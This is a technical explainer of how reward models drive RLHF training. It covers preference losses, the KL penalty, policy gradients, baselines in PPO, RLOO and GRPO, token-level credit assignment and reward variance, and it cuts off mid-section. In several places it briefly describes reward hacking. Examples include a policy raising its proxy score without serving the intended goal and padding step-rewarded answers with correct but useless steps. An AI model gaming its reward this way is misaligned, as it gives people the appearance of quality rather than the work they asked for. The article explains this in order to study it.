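# Reward models in RLHF: the gradient signal they give to language models

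## How preferences become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models on human judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. A neural network called the reward model learns from these judgements to score any response, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The method is meant for goals that are easy to recognise but hard to specify, such as a clear summary or a tactful reply. Researchers developed it on simulated robots and Atari games before applying it to text, and ChatGPT made it widely known.

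RLHF is now one part of post-training, the work that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists it beside instruction tuning, which teaches a model the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which improves performance on tasks whose answers can be checked. RLHF is used for tasks that have no such check. The people who compared responses influence its reinforcement-learning stage only through one number per response.

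### From comparisons to scores

The standard example of the pipeline comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The team started with supervised fine-tuning, training GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked sets of four to nine responses to about 33,000 prompts, with most of the responses written by the fine-tuned models. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses yield 36 comparisons. The team trained the reward model on these pairs. In the last step, the fine-tuned model answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and the reinforcement-learning algorithm used the scores to update the language model.

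The reward model is itself a language model, modified to output a score instead of text. Ouyang and colleagues took a fine-tuned model with 6 billion parameters, removed the final layer, which predicts the next token, and trained the rest to output a single number for a prompt and a response. The number rates the whole response, as in the earlier *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which used one score as the reward for an entire summary.

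Getting from pairs to scores takes an assumption about how preferences arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a latent strength and makes the chance of preferring one response to another depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gap between two scores determines the predicted odds that people prefer the higher-scoring response. A gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% preference; a gap of 2 means about 7.4 to 1, or 88%. Gaps also add up, so if response A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, the model must predict that people prefer A to C 88% of the time, even if their actual preferences differ. Lambert calls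 the assumption a useful approximation that often works well, which seems about right.

To fit the scores, developers minimise the negative log-probability of the choices people made. For a pair in which the labeller chose y⁺ and rejected y⁻, this gives

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The table shows the loss as the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses grows. The last column gives the slope of the loss, which is how strongly a single pair pushes the two scores apart.

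| Score gap (chosen minus rejected) | Predicted preference for the chosen response | Loss | Pull on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A pair that the reward model scores in the wrong order produces a large gradient and a well-separated pair produces a small one, but the gradient never reaches zero. If labellers always chose the same response, the loss would keep falling as the gap between the two scores widened. Disagreement among labellers limits the gap. If 73% of them choose one response and 27% the other, the average loss is lowest at a gap of about 1, because widening it further adds more loss on the minority's labels than it removes on the majority's. The size of the gap therefore reflects how consistent the labellers were. This only holds if the reward model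 does not memorise individual labels, which it can easily do. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all pairs into one dataset, the model overfitted in a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons from one prompt together.

Labellers often disagree. In the InstructGPT project (Ouyang et al.), two labellers agreed on a comparison 72.6% of the time. If every pair of responses had the same reward gap, this rate of agreement would mean that each labeller picked the favoured response about 84% of the time, rather than 73%, and that the gap was about 1.6. The project's reward models matched labellers' choices about as often as labellers agreed with each other. Their accuracy was 72.4% for the labellers whose comparisons they were trained on and 69.6% for other labellers.

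Because the loss contains only a difference, a part of the score remains undetermined. Add any constant c to the scores of all responses to a prompt, and the loss does not move:

(r(x, y⁺) + c) − (r(x, y⁻) + c) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

Scores of 2 and 1 fit the data as well as scores of 102 and 101. The added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because labellers only compare responses to the same prompt. A response that scores 5 on one prompt therefore isn't necessarily better than a response that scores 3 on another. Developers set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted all scores so that the answers written by their contractors averaged 0.

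### The objective and its gradient

In the reinforcement-learning stage the language model goes by the name of policy, written π(y | x): for a prompt x, it is a probability distribution over responses y. Training starts from the supervised model, here π₀, and tries to maximise

J = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second is the KL penalty, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point by averaging log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over those responses. A larger coefficient β penalizes this movement more heavily.

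The penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy for the intended goal. Without the penalty, the policy can raise its score in ways that do not serve that goal, which is known as reward hacking. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) adds that optimisation without the penalty makes the model's text less coherent.

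One can also fold the penalty into the score and treat the result as the reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

If β = 0.1 and training has made a response ten times as likely as it was at the start, its score falls by 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23.

The policy that maximises J gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If two responses were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 1, the optimal policy favours the higher-scoring one by 2.7 to 1 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 to 1 when β is 0.1. A weak penalty therefore turns the reward model's 73% preference into near certainty. The undetermined constant does not affect this policy. Adding c to every score for a prompt multiplies every term by exp(c/β), which cancels when the probabilities are normalised. Rafailov and colleagues state as lemmas that reward functions differing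 only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and have the same optimal policy.

Nobody can compute this optimum directly, since it would require a sum over all possible texts. Nor can an optimiser simply differentiate the score of a sampled response with respect to the policy's parameters θ, because text consists of discrete tokens and does not vary smoothly. The way round this is the policy gradient. For one prompt, and leaving the penalty aside for a moment, the average score is a sum over responses:

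J = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y)

Only π depends on θ, so the gradient is

∇J = Σ ∇π(y | x) · r(x, y)

The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇ log π = ∇π / π, and hence ∇π = π · ∇ log π. Substituting this turns the sum back into an average over the policy's own responses:

∇J = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) = E[r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)]

The algorithm estimates the average of r · ∇ log π from a small sample of responses, which the policy generates and the reward model scores. To include the penalty, it can replace r with R and treat R as a fixed number. R depends on π, but the extra term this ignores averages to zero.

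In the formula, the vector ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes response y more likely, and it comes entirely from the policy. The score is a single number that multiplies this vector. Its sign determines whether the update makes y more or less likely, and its magnitude scales the update. The derivation never differentiates r, so the reward model contributes no direction of its own and no information about why a response is good. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a language model for mathematics, calls this weight the "gradient coefficient" and uses the same formula for ordinary supervised fine-tuning, where every token of the training text has a coefficient of 1. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient can vary and can be negative.

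### Baselines and advantages

The gradient has the same blind spot as the loss. For any number b that does not depend on the response,

E[b · ∇ log π(y | x)] = b · Σ ∇π(y | x) = b · ∇(1) = 0

because the probabilities always sum to one and the gradient of a constant is zero. One may therefore subtract b from every score without changing the expected gradient. Such a number is a baseline, and the reward minus the baseline is the advantage.

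A baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged but reduces estimator variance, the random scatter of a gradient estimated from a finite sample. Suppose four sampled responses score 102, 101, 101 and 100. Without a baseline, the algorithm pushes up the probability of all four almost equally, at the expense of responses the policy didn't happen to sample. Over very many samples, the effect of the scores' common part would cancel, because the other responses would be sampled and pushed up too. With only four samples, it far outweighs the effect of the difference between the best response and the worst. Subtracting a baseline of 101 makes the weights 1, 0, 0 and −1.

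Three algorithms account for much of RLHF practice, and the difference that matters here is where each gets its baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, trains another network, the value function, to predict the reward still to come, given the part of the response already written. This prediction is the baseline, so it changes from token to token. PPO therefore has to keep another large model in memory and train it while the policy is also changing.

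REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) does not need a learned value network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and gives each one the average reward of the others as its baseline. Excluding a response's own reward from its baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. Ahmadian and colleagues argued that this simpler approach is enough because a pretrained model concentrates its probability on few continuations, which makes the variance that PPO was designed to reduce less of a problem. In their experiments with Llama and Pythia models, on a dialogue and a summarisation dataset, even plain REINFORCE-style training beat PPO by between 3.2% and 20.3% in win rate. That result is specific to their settings and their tuning of PPO, but it shows that RLHF can work without an elaborate baseline.

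Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, subtracts the mean reward of the whole group from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Including a response's own reward in the mean makes little difference. Lambert shows that the leave-one-out advantage, which excludes that reward from the mean, equals the advantage over the group mean multiplied by K/(K − 1), where K is the group size. *DeepSeekMath* uses 64 responses per question, so the factor is 1.016.

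### One update, step by step

Suppose the policy writes four responses to a prompt, and the reward model scores A at 2, B and C at 1, and D at 0. This example omits the KL penalty for simplicity. The group mean is 1. Under leave-one-out, each response's baseline is the average of the other three scores, which is 0.67 for A and 1.33 for D. For PPO, the table assumes a value function that predicts a score of 0.8 from the prompt, and it uses only that first prediction.

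| Response | Score | Advantage over the group mean | RLOO advantage | PPO advantage (value 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +1 | +1.33 | +1.2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.2 |
| D | 0 | −1 | −1.33 | −0.8 |

Each value in the leave-one-out column is 4/3 times the corresponding group-mean value, as the formula requires. PPO also pushes B and C up a little, because its value function predicted too low a reward for the prompt.

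With the group mean as baseline, the estimated gradient is

¼ · (∇ log π(A | x) − ∇ log π(D | x))

B and C drop out. The policy wrote them and the reward model scored them, but they served only to locate the average.

Suppose a toy policy can write only these four responses, starts with a 25% probability on each, and has one adjustable parameter per response, its logit (the number from which softmax computes the probability). A step of size 1 along this gradient raises the logit of A by 0.25 and lowers that of D by 0.25. The new probabilities are 31.6% for A, 24.6% each for B and C, and 19.2% for D, and the expected score rises from 1 to 1.12. B and C become slightly less likely although their advantage is zero, because A gains more than D loses and the probabilities must sum to 100%. In a real language model, the responses share billions of parameters, so the step also changes the probabilities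 of many texts that resemble A or D but were never sampled or scored.

### Order, spread, scale, granularity and errors

The usual yardstick for a reward model is whether it puts responses in the right order. This requires something to compare it with. The literature distinguishes the proxy reward r, which training actually uses, from a ground-truth reward g, which expresses what people want and which is normally out of reach. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define ranking accuracy for a prompt as the share of response pairs for which

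sign(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) = sign(g(x, y) − g(x, y′))

The sign is 1, 0 or −1, so a tie counts as correct only if the ground truth also has a tie. The four responses above form six pairs. If the ground-truth order is A, B, C, D, the reward model gets every pair right except B and C, which it ties, so its accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. If B and C are equally good, its accuracy is 100%, and a model that instead scored them 1.01 and 0.99 would get 83%. Accuracy also depends on which pairs are tested. Razin and colleagues point out that in RLHF the reward model scores only on-policy responses, those sampled from the policy being trained, whereas benchmarks mostly contain responses from elsewhere, and that accuracy on one kind may be a poor predictor of accuracy on the other.

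The order of the scores determines which responses in a group get larger weights, but not how large the weights are. Suppose the reward model instead gives the four responses 1.02, 1, 1 and 0.98. The order and the accuracy stay the same, but the highest and lowest advantages over the group mean shrink from ±1 to ±0.02, which makes the gradient fifty times smaller. The gradient shrinks because the scores have a smaller spread, which is the distance between the scores of responses that the policy is likely to write for this prompt.

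The scale of a reward model's scores depends on the units chosen. Multiplying every score on every prompt by ten makes every advantage ten times larger but leaves the responses in the same position relative to each other. This has the same effect as raising the learning rate by a factor of ten and cutting β to a tenth. A reward model can have a large scale and still show little spread on a given prompt if its large differences occur on other prompts or involve responses the policy never writes. Razin and colleagues therefore normalise scores before comparing the spread of different reward models.

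B and C had exactly the same score, which a network that outputs real numbers would hardly ever produce. It would give them something like 1.03 and 0.97, and the update would make B more likely and C less likely. If B is slightly better, the finer score reflects a difference that the tie omits. If the two are equally good, the update separates them for no reason. Ranking accuracy alone does not determine the right granularity, meaning how finely a score should distinguish between responses.

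The effect of an error, meaning a difference between r and g, depends on which responses it affects. An error that adds 1 to all four scores doesn't change the update, because the baseline removes it. If D is actually the best of the four, the same update makes the best response less likely. If the reward model badly overrates a fifth response that the policy would write once in a million attempts, the error doesn't affect the gradient until training has made that response likely enough to appear in a group.

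## Gradients through the reward model and credit for single tokens

In standard RLHF, neither a unit test nor a reward model gives training a slope to follow, although the reward model's score can take any real value and a unit test only passes or fails. The score is continuous in the sense that it can take any value, but whether it is differentiable depends on how it responds to a small change in some other variable, so we have to specify which variable.

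The score is differentiable with respect to the reward model's own weights, which lets developers train the model. It is also differentiable with respect to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network substitutes for each token (a word or part of a word) in its input. But using the score's gradient to train the policy directly would require the derivative with respect to the policy's parameters, and the chain rule can't be applied through the step where the policy samples tokens.

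### Why sampling breaks the chain rule

Suppose the policy has to answer "yes" or "no", and the reward model scores "yes" at 2 and "no" at 0. The policy gives "yes" a probability p of 0.6. To sample an answer, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "yes" if the number is below p. If it draws 0.5, raising p to 0.61 doesn't change the answer or its score, so the derivative of the sampled score with respect to p is zero. The same is true for any other draw, except one exactly equal to p, where the score jumps and has no derivative. But the average score is 2p, so its derivative is 2.

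The policy gradient finds this rate without differentiating the reward model. It multiplies the score of "yes" by the derivative of log p, which is 1/p. Since "yes" comes up with probability p, the average is p × 2 × 1/p = 2. The calculation would be the same if the 2 came from a unit test. Rafailov and colleagues call the RLHF objective non-differentiable because language is discrete. This is slightly loose, because the average score is differentiable even though the path through a sampled text is not.

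### Direct backpropagation in image models

Image generators based on diffusion don't have this problem. They start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, each a smooth function of the pixel values and the generator's weights. Backpropagation can therefore run from the score to the pixels and back through the denoising steps to the weights. ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp, three methods from 2023 and 2024, fine-tune image generators this way. ReFL takes the gradient at a single late step, while DRaFT and AlignProp can backpropagate through all the steps or only the later ones. Using only the later steps saves memory but biases the gradient, because it omits the effect of earlier steps.

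Following even an exact gradient is risky because it points towards the change in the pixels that raises the score fastest, whether or not people would see an improvement. It can also lead to images unlike any the reward model was trained on.

### Relaxing the tokens

To do the same with text, one has to replace the sampled token with something that varies smoothly. The simplest choice is a weighted average of token embeddings. If the policy gives one word 80% and another 20%, the reward model receives 0.8 times the first embedding plus 0.2 times the second. The Gumbel-softmax method keeps some randomness in this blend by adding random numbers from a Gumbel distribution to the logits, dividing by a temperature and applying softmax. The result is a mixture at higher temperatures and, near temperature zero, a single token drawn with the probability the policy gives it. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026)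 reports that lowering the temperature reduces bias but increases variance.

A blend is not a word, however, and the reward model has only learned to score words. Straight-through estimation avoids this by using the real token to compute the score and the blend to compute the gradient:

e = e_blend + stop(e_token − e_blend)

The stop operator treats its contents as a constant during differentiation. The two blends cancel in the forward pass, so the reward model scores real text. In the backward pass, the gradient flows through the first term as if the input had been the blend.

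Both methods are biased, and the bias can reverse the direction of the update. Suppose two candidate words have embeddings 0 and 1, and the reward model's score at e is 5e − 4e², so the words score 0 and 1. If the policy chooses the better word 80% of the time, the true gradient with respect to that probability is +1. But the blended embedding is 0.8, where the slope of the score is −1.4. Straight-through estimation uses the slopes at the real words, 5 and −3, which also average 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−3) = −1.4. Both methods push the policy away from the better word because the score peaks at 1.56 between the two embeddings, where there is no word, and training on real text does not rule out such peaks.

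The policy and the reward model also need the same vocabulary, or at least a large overlap, because the policy's token probabilities have to correspond to entries in the reward model's embedding table.

### Results with language models

*GRADE* (Nel, 2025) replaced policy gradients with backpropagation through Gumbel-softmax. Its straight-through version reached a test reward of 0.763, against 0.510 for PPO, and its gradients had less than a fourteenth of the variance of REINFORCE's. The gain in reward is large, but reward is also the quantity the method can most easily exploit.

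In *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and fill in many tokens in parallel. Their method gives more weight to the blend when the model is confident, because the blend is then close to a real embedding, and more weight to the sampled token when the model is uncertain. On one set of prompts, at the higher of two sampling temperatures, steering a 7-billion-parameter model this way raised the best reward among four responses from 2.99 to 3.91, but a separate judge model's rating rose only from 4.15 to 4.25. When the team took more than four gradient steps at a time, the judge's ratings collapsed, which they interpret as over-optimisation.

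Tejaswi and colleagues also trained models on the steered responses. These models earned up to 70% more reward than models trained with a policy-gradient method for the same number of steps, according to the reward model used for steering. But differentiating through the reward model takes time, and the new method was faster in wall-clock time in only one of four settings.

Direct backpropagation is not yet a replacement for the policy gradient. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), which uses reward-model gradients to choose words during generation, warns that these gradients can be noisy or semantically inconsistent for single tokens. Relaxed tokens also do not require a differentiable reward. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) adds random noise to blended tokens, which gives them a probability, and then applies the ordinary policy gradient.

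### One score for every token

A gradient through the reward model would at least indicate which tokens matter. The policy gradient doesn't. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so

A · ∇log π(y | x) = Σ A · ∇log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where A is the response's advantage. Every token gets the same A. *ARCA* (2026) describes this as broadcasting the advantage uniformly over the response.

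Suppose someone asks how to store fresh basil, and the policy writes: "Trim the stems. Stand them in a glass of water. Keep the glass in the fridge." The first two sentences are good advice, but refrigeration blackens basil. The reward model scores the response at −1, and the average score for this prompt is 0. The table shows how five methods might distribute the credit. The numbers are invented, and only their signs and proportions within a column matter.

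| Sentence | One final score | Value function | Attention | Gradient weighting | Step-level judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trim the stems. | −1 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Stand them in a glass of water. | −1 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Keep the glass in the fridge. | −1 | −1.6 | −0.6 | −2 | −1 |

With one final score, the update makes all three sentences less likely, including the two good ones. Other responses in the group can offset this effect. Suppose the group contains one other response, which is identical except that it ends "on the counter", and it scores +1. The two responses share every token up to "Keep the glass" and have advantages of −1 and +1, so the contributions of the shared tokens cancel exactly and the whole update comes from the words that differ.

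The cancellation is exact only because the wording matches. If the better response begins "Snip the ends", the update makes one good opening less likely and an equally good one more likely. Over enough samples, these chance effects average out, because a token's expected credit depends only on how responses containing it tend to turn out. A single final score therefore gives a gradient that is correct on average but noisy, and the noise tends to increase with response length. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) defends the single score. The main argument for finer credit is that it lets the model learn from fewer samples.

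### Spreading the score over the response

PPO's value function offers one way to assign credit within a response. Suppose it predicts a final score of 0 before the response begins, 0.2 after the first sentence and 0.6 after the second, but the actual score is −1. The changes are +0.2, +0.4 and −1.6, which add up to −1 and assign the drop to the text after the second sentence. In practice, PPO usually mixes these changes with the final outcome, so some of the −1.6 reaches the earlier sentences too. The method also depends on accurate predictions. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) notes that inaccurate value estimates make training unstable on long sequences.

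*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the score among the tokens in proportion to their attention weights in the reward model's last layer, which the model already computes. If the score is −1 and the third sentence gets 60% of the attention, that sentence receives −0.6.

Chan and colleagues prove that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because the shares add up to 1 and every response therefore keeps its total reward. The guarantee doesn't extend to individual updates. PPO credits a token only with rewards from that point onwards, which is normally harmless because a token can't affect earlier rewards. Here a token can affect them, because the score and the attention weights are computed from the finished text. The fridge sentence therefore receives only −0.6, although it causes the entire −1.

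Attention weights are never negative, so all tokens in a response get rewards of the same sign, a limitation that Chan and colleagues acknowledge. That sign depends on the zero point of the scores, which is a convention. Adding 2 to every score would give the basil response +1, and the fridge sentence would receive the largest positive share. A good value function would offset some of this by subtracting the usual reward at that point.

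In the experiments, using attention helped, but spreading the score evenly provided much of the benefit. An even spread gives every token an equal share of the score, so it contains no information about which tokens matter.

| Average reward during training | One final score | Even spread | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews (GPT-2) | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries (GPT-J, 6 billion parameters) | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
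| Dialogue (OpenLLaMA, 7 billion parameters) | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On dialogue, the even spread achieved about 86% of the gain. On film reviews, it did worse than a single final score, so the attention weights clearly helped there. On summaries, the difference was within the margin of error. An automated judge preferred the attention-trained dialogue model's responses to the standard model's 69% of the time, so the benefit wasn't limited to the reward.

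### Credit from prefixes and gradients

Another method scores the response after each token and uses the change in score as that token's credit. *RED* (2024) reports consistent improvements over a single reward at the end of the response. But *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on Qwen3-14B-Base and found a win rate of 13.2% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, compared with 37.4% for ordinary GRPO. The two papers used different models and training algorithms. A likely weakness of the method is that reward models learn from complete responses, so partial ones are unfamiliar input.

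Hu and colleagues' own method uses the reward model's derivative again, but only to weight tokens. They backpropagate the score of a finished response to its token embeddings and use a straight-through link to carry the gradient on to the policy's logits. This estimates how much making each token more likely would change the score. They turn the estimates into weights that average 1 over the response and multiply the usual GRPO advantage. Because the policy never follows the reward model's gradient directly, a bad estimate can give a token too much or too little weight but can't reverse the sign of its update. For the same reason, the good sentences in the basil response still lose probability, though less than the bad one.

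The method raised the AlpacaEval win rate of Qwen3-14B-Base from 37.4% to 49.6% and added at most 9% to computing time across the models tested. Shuffling the same weights among the tokens of each response cut the rate to 32.6%, so their positions matter. The size of the gain is less certain. It was only 4 points with a different cap on the weights, and under 1 point for the instruction-tuned version of the same model, which is less than the variation between training runs.

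### Judging step by step

A step-level judge evaluates each part of a response separately, so it can reward the first two basil sentences and penalise the third without inferring anything from the total. This works best where the steps are distinct and checkable. Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*, built such a judge for proofs in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked mathematics. It rates each step separately for logic, fit with the current state of the proof and clarity. The ratings are integers, and their probabilities also yield a fractional score. Fit needs its own rating because a step can be mathematically true and still useless for the current goal.

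Judging a solution step by step doesn't always mean assigning credit step by step. In *Spectral Policy Optimization*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) have a strong language model check a wrong solution sentence by sentence to find the first error. The solution earns partial credit based on the fraction of steps before the error, which is three-fifths if the error is in the fourth of five steps. GRPO then applies the resulting advantage to every token as usual, so a mostly sound solution gets a milder penalty, but its correct steps are penalized along with the wrong one.

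Some faults don't belong to any particular sentence. If an answer about basil leaves out the water, every sentence in it may be correct, and only a judgement of the whole response will catch the omission. Chen and colleagues also warn that reward models for single steps are vulnerable to reward hacking and often miss logical dependencies between steps. If the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, a policy can increase it by writing more steps that are correct but contribute nothing.

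## Reward variance: how far the scores separate likely responses

Whichever tokens receive the credit, the size of an update depends on the spread of the scores. Reward variance puts a number on that spread. It is the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to one prompt:

Var = E[(r(x, y) − E[r(x, y)])²] = ½ · E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²]

Here y and y′ are independent draws from the policy, so the variance is half the average squared gap between the scores of two random responses. The earlier example, with scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 and a 25% chance of each response, has a reward variance of 0.5. The squeezed scores of 1.02, 1, 1 and 0.98, which have the same ranking accuracy, have a variance of only 0.0002.

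Reward variance depends on the policy as much as on the reward model. If the scores stay at 2, 1, 1 and 0 but the policy writes the best response 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the variance falls to 0.06. Low variance is harmless here because the policy has little left to learn, but it is a problem when all the likely responses are about equally bad.

### Two responses

Suppose the policy writes a better response with probability p and a worse one otherwise, and the better one scores Δ higher. If θ is the logit that sets p, so that p = σ(θ), the expected score is a constant plus pΔ. The derivative of σ is p(1 − p), which gives

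gradient = p(1 − p)Δ and reward variance = p(1 − p)Δ²

Both shrink when the gap closes, and both shrink when the policy almost always writes the same response.

The variance of the gradient estimate behaves differently from the reward variance. With the mean score as baseline, one sampled response gives a gradient estimate of (1 − p)²Δ if it is the better one and p²Δ if it is the worse one. These estimates average to the true gradient, p(1 − p)Δ, and their variance is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)²Δ².

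| Chance of the better response | Score gap | Gradient | Reward variance | Estimator variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.058 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0095 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 0 |

When the policy writes the better response 50% of the time, reward variance is at its highest. Estimator variance is zero there, because raising the probability of the better response and lowering that of the worse one are the same update. The signal is weak and noisy if the policy rarely writes the better response. At 1%, for example, the gradient is small, and a single estimate of it is typically off by about ten times the gradient's size.

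### Vanishing gradients

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version of this for policies that choose tokens by softmax. With rewards between −1 and 1, the gradient of the expected reward for a prompt satisfies

‖∇E[r(x, y)]‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · s^(2/3)

where s is the standard deviation of the reward (the square root of reward variance), L is the length of the response in tokens and γ measures how strongly the parameters can move the logits. If the standard deviation falls by a factor of 1,000, the upper limit on the gradient falls by a factor of 100. The average reward doesn't appear in the formula, so the gradient can vanish while the policy is still far from good.

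The bound works in only one direction, so high reward variance does not guarantee a large gradient. Suppose a policy has a separate logit for each of 10,000 equally likely responses, half of which score 1 and half −1. The reward variance is 1, but the gradient has a length of only 0.01, because each logit controls a single response with a tiny probability. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on multimodal reasoning, gives a bound in the other direction, stating that expected progress is at least proportional to reward variance. However, the constant depends on the policy and would be tiny in an example like this one. Real language models share parameters between responses, so many small updates can add up if the score differences follow a pattern.

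PPO has the same problem, since its gradient equals the ordinary policy gradient at the start of each iteration. The Adam optimiser doesn't solve it either, because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so prompts with little spread in their scores still contribute almost nothing compared with the others.

Razin and colleagues looked for the effect in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation tasks, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the tasks, many prompts had a low average reward and almost no spread in reward. In one of these, NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a passage, the pretrained model often continued the passage instead of answering, so its likely outputs all scored about equally badly. Across NarrativeQA prompts, the correlation between the initial spread and the change in average reward was 0.48 under reinforcement learning and 0.05 under supervised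 fine-tuning.

To test whether such prompts are hard only because the policy never samples a good answer, the team ran classification experiments with few enough labels to compute the gradient exactly. They first trained networks to spread their guesses over several labels per input, then rewarded a single label. When that label was not one of those learned earlier, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time, even with exact gradients. Supervised training reached a high reward quickly, because its gradient does not vanish when the correct answer is unlikely.

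This suggests another reason for the supervised stage that precedes reinforcement learning in RLHF. On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning alone reached a training reward of 0.101. Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and a bonus for randomness all lowered the reward, while supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning raised it to 0.537. A supervised stage with only 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the steps still led to 96% of the final reward reached with the full stage. These experiments used small models, and none of the rewards came from human feedback.

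### Three theorems on training time

In their 2025 paper on reward models as teachers, Razin and colleagues extended the result from a single gradient to the whole course of training. They assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, which removes estimator variance from the picture. Under these assumptions, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least

C · V^(−1/3)

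where V is the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. C depends on the size of the increase, the KL penalty, the response length and how strongly the parameters move the logits. If V falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises by a factor of 10. The bound applies to the ground-truth reward as well as to the proxy.

The proof shows that the initial gradient and the higher derivatives are both small. The second part is needed because a gradient that starts small could otherwise grow quickly during training. The paper acknowledges one remaining gap, which is that C could shrink if the network's logits became much more sensitive to its parameters during training.

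The paper's other two theorems require tabular policies, which have a separate logit for every possible response. One of them shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which improvement takes arbitrarily long, and an almost completely inaccurate one with which it is fast. The accurate model ranks every response correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. The inaccurate one gives a very good response the top score and ranks all the others below it in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible responses, its ranking accuracy is at most 0.2%, but training only needs to make that one response more likely. How long this takes depends on how likely the response was under the starting policy, and the KL penalty must be weak enough to allow it.

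If the accurate model squeezed all its scores into a narrow band, a developer could multiply them to spread them out. This wouldn't work if the model gave a high score to a response that the starting policy almost never writes and nearly equal scores to everything else. The scores would already fill the permitted range, so the developer couldn't scale them up, even though the responses the policy is likely to write would score almost the same.

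The remaining theorem states that the best reward model depends on the starting policy. For example, two reward models might each give 1 to a different one of two equally good responses, and −1 to everything else. If the policy writes the first response 20% of the time and the second 0.01% of the time, the reward variance is 0.64 under the first reward model and 0.0004 under the second. For a policy with those two probabilities swapped, the variances swap too, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for both policies.

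These theorems prove that such reward models exist but don't show that they are common. Accuracy still matters in best-of-N sampling, where the policy writes several responses and the reward model picks one. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there, because only the order of the scores affects which response it picks.

### Five mixes of preference data

To test the theory on a real language model, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B. They treated ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the ground truth and used it to relabel the UltraFeedback preference dataset. They used about 33,000 prompts to train reward models and kept about 8,300 for reinforcement learning.

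They trained five reward models that differed only in the source of their response pairs. The pairs were on-policy (written by Pythia) for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback and were written by other models. A sixth reward model was perfectly accurate but had low variance. It used ArmoRM's scores, multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts.

The team normalised each reward model's scores by dividing them by their standard deviation over 5,000 responses, ten for each of 500 prompts. This made the total variance of each model's scores 1, so reward variance is roughly the share of that total that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which the baseline removes.

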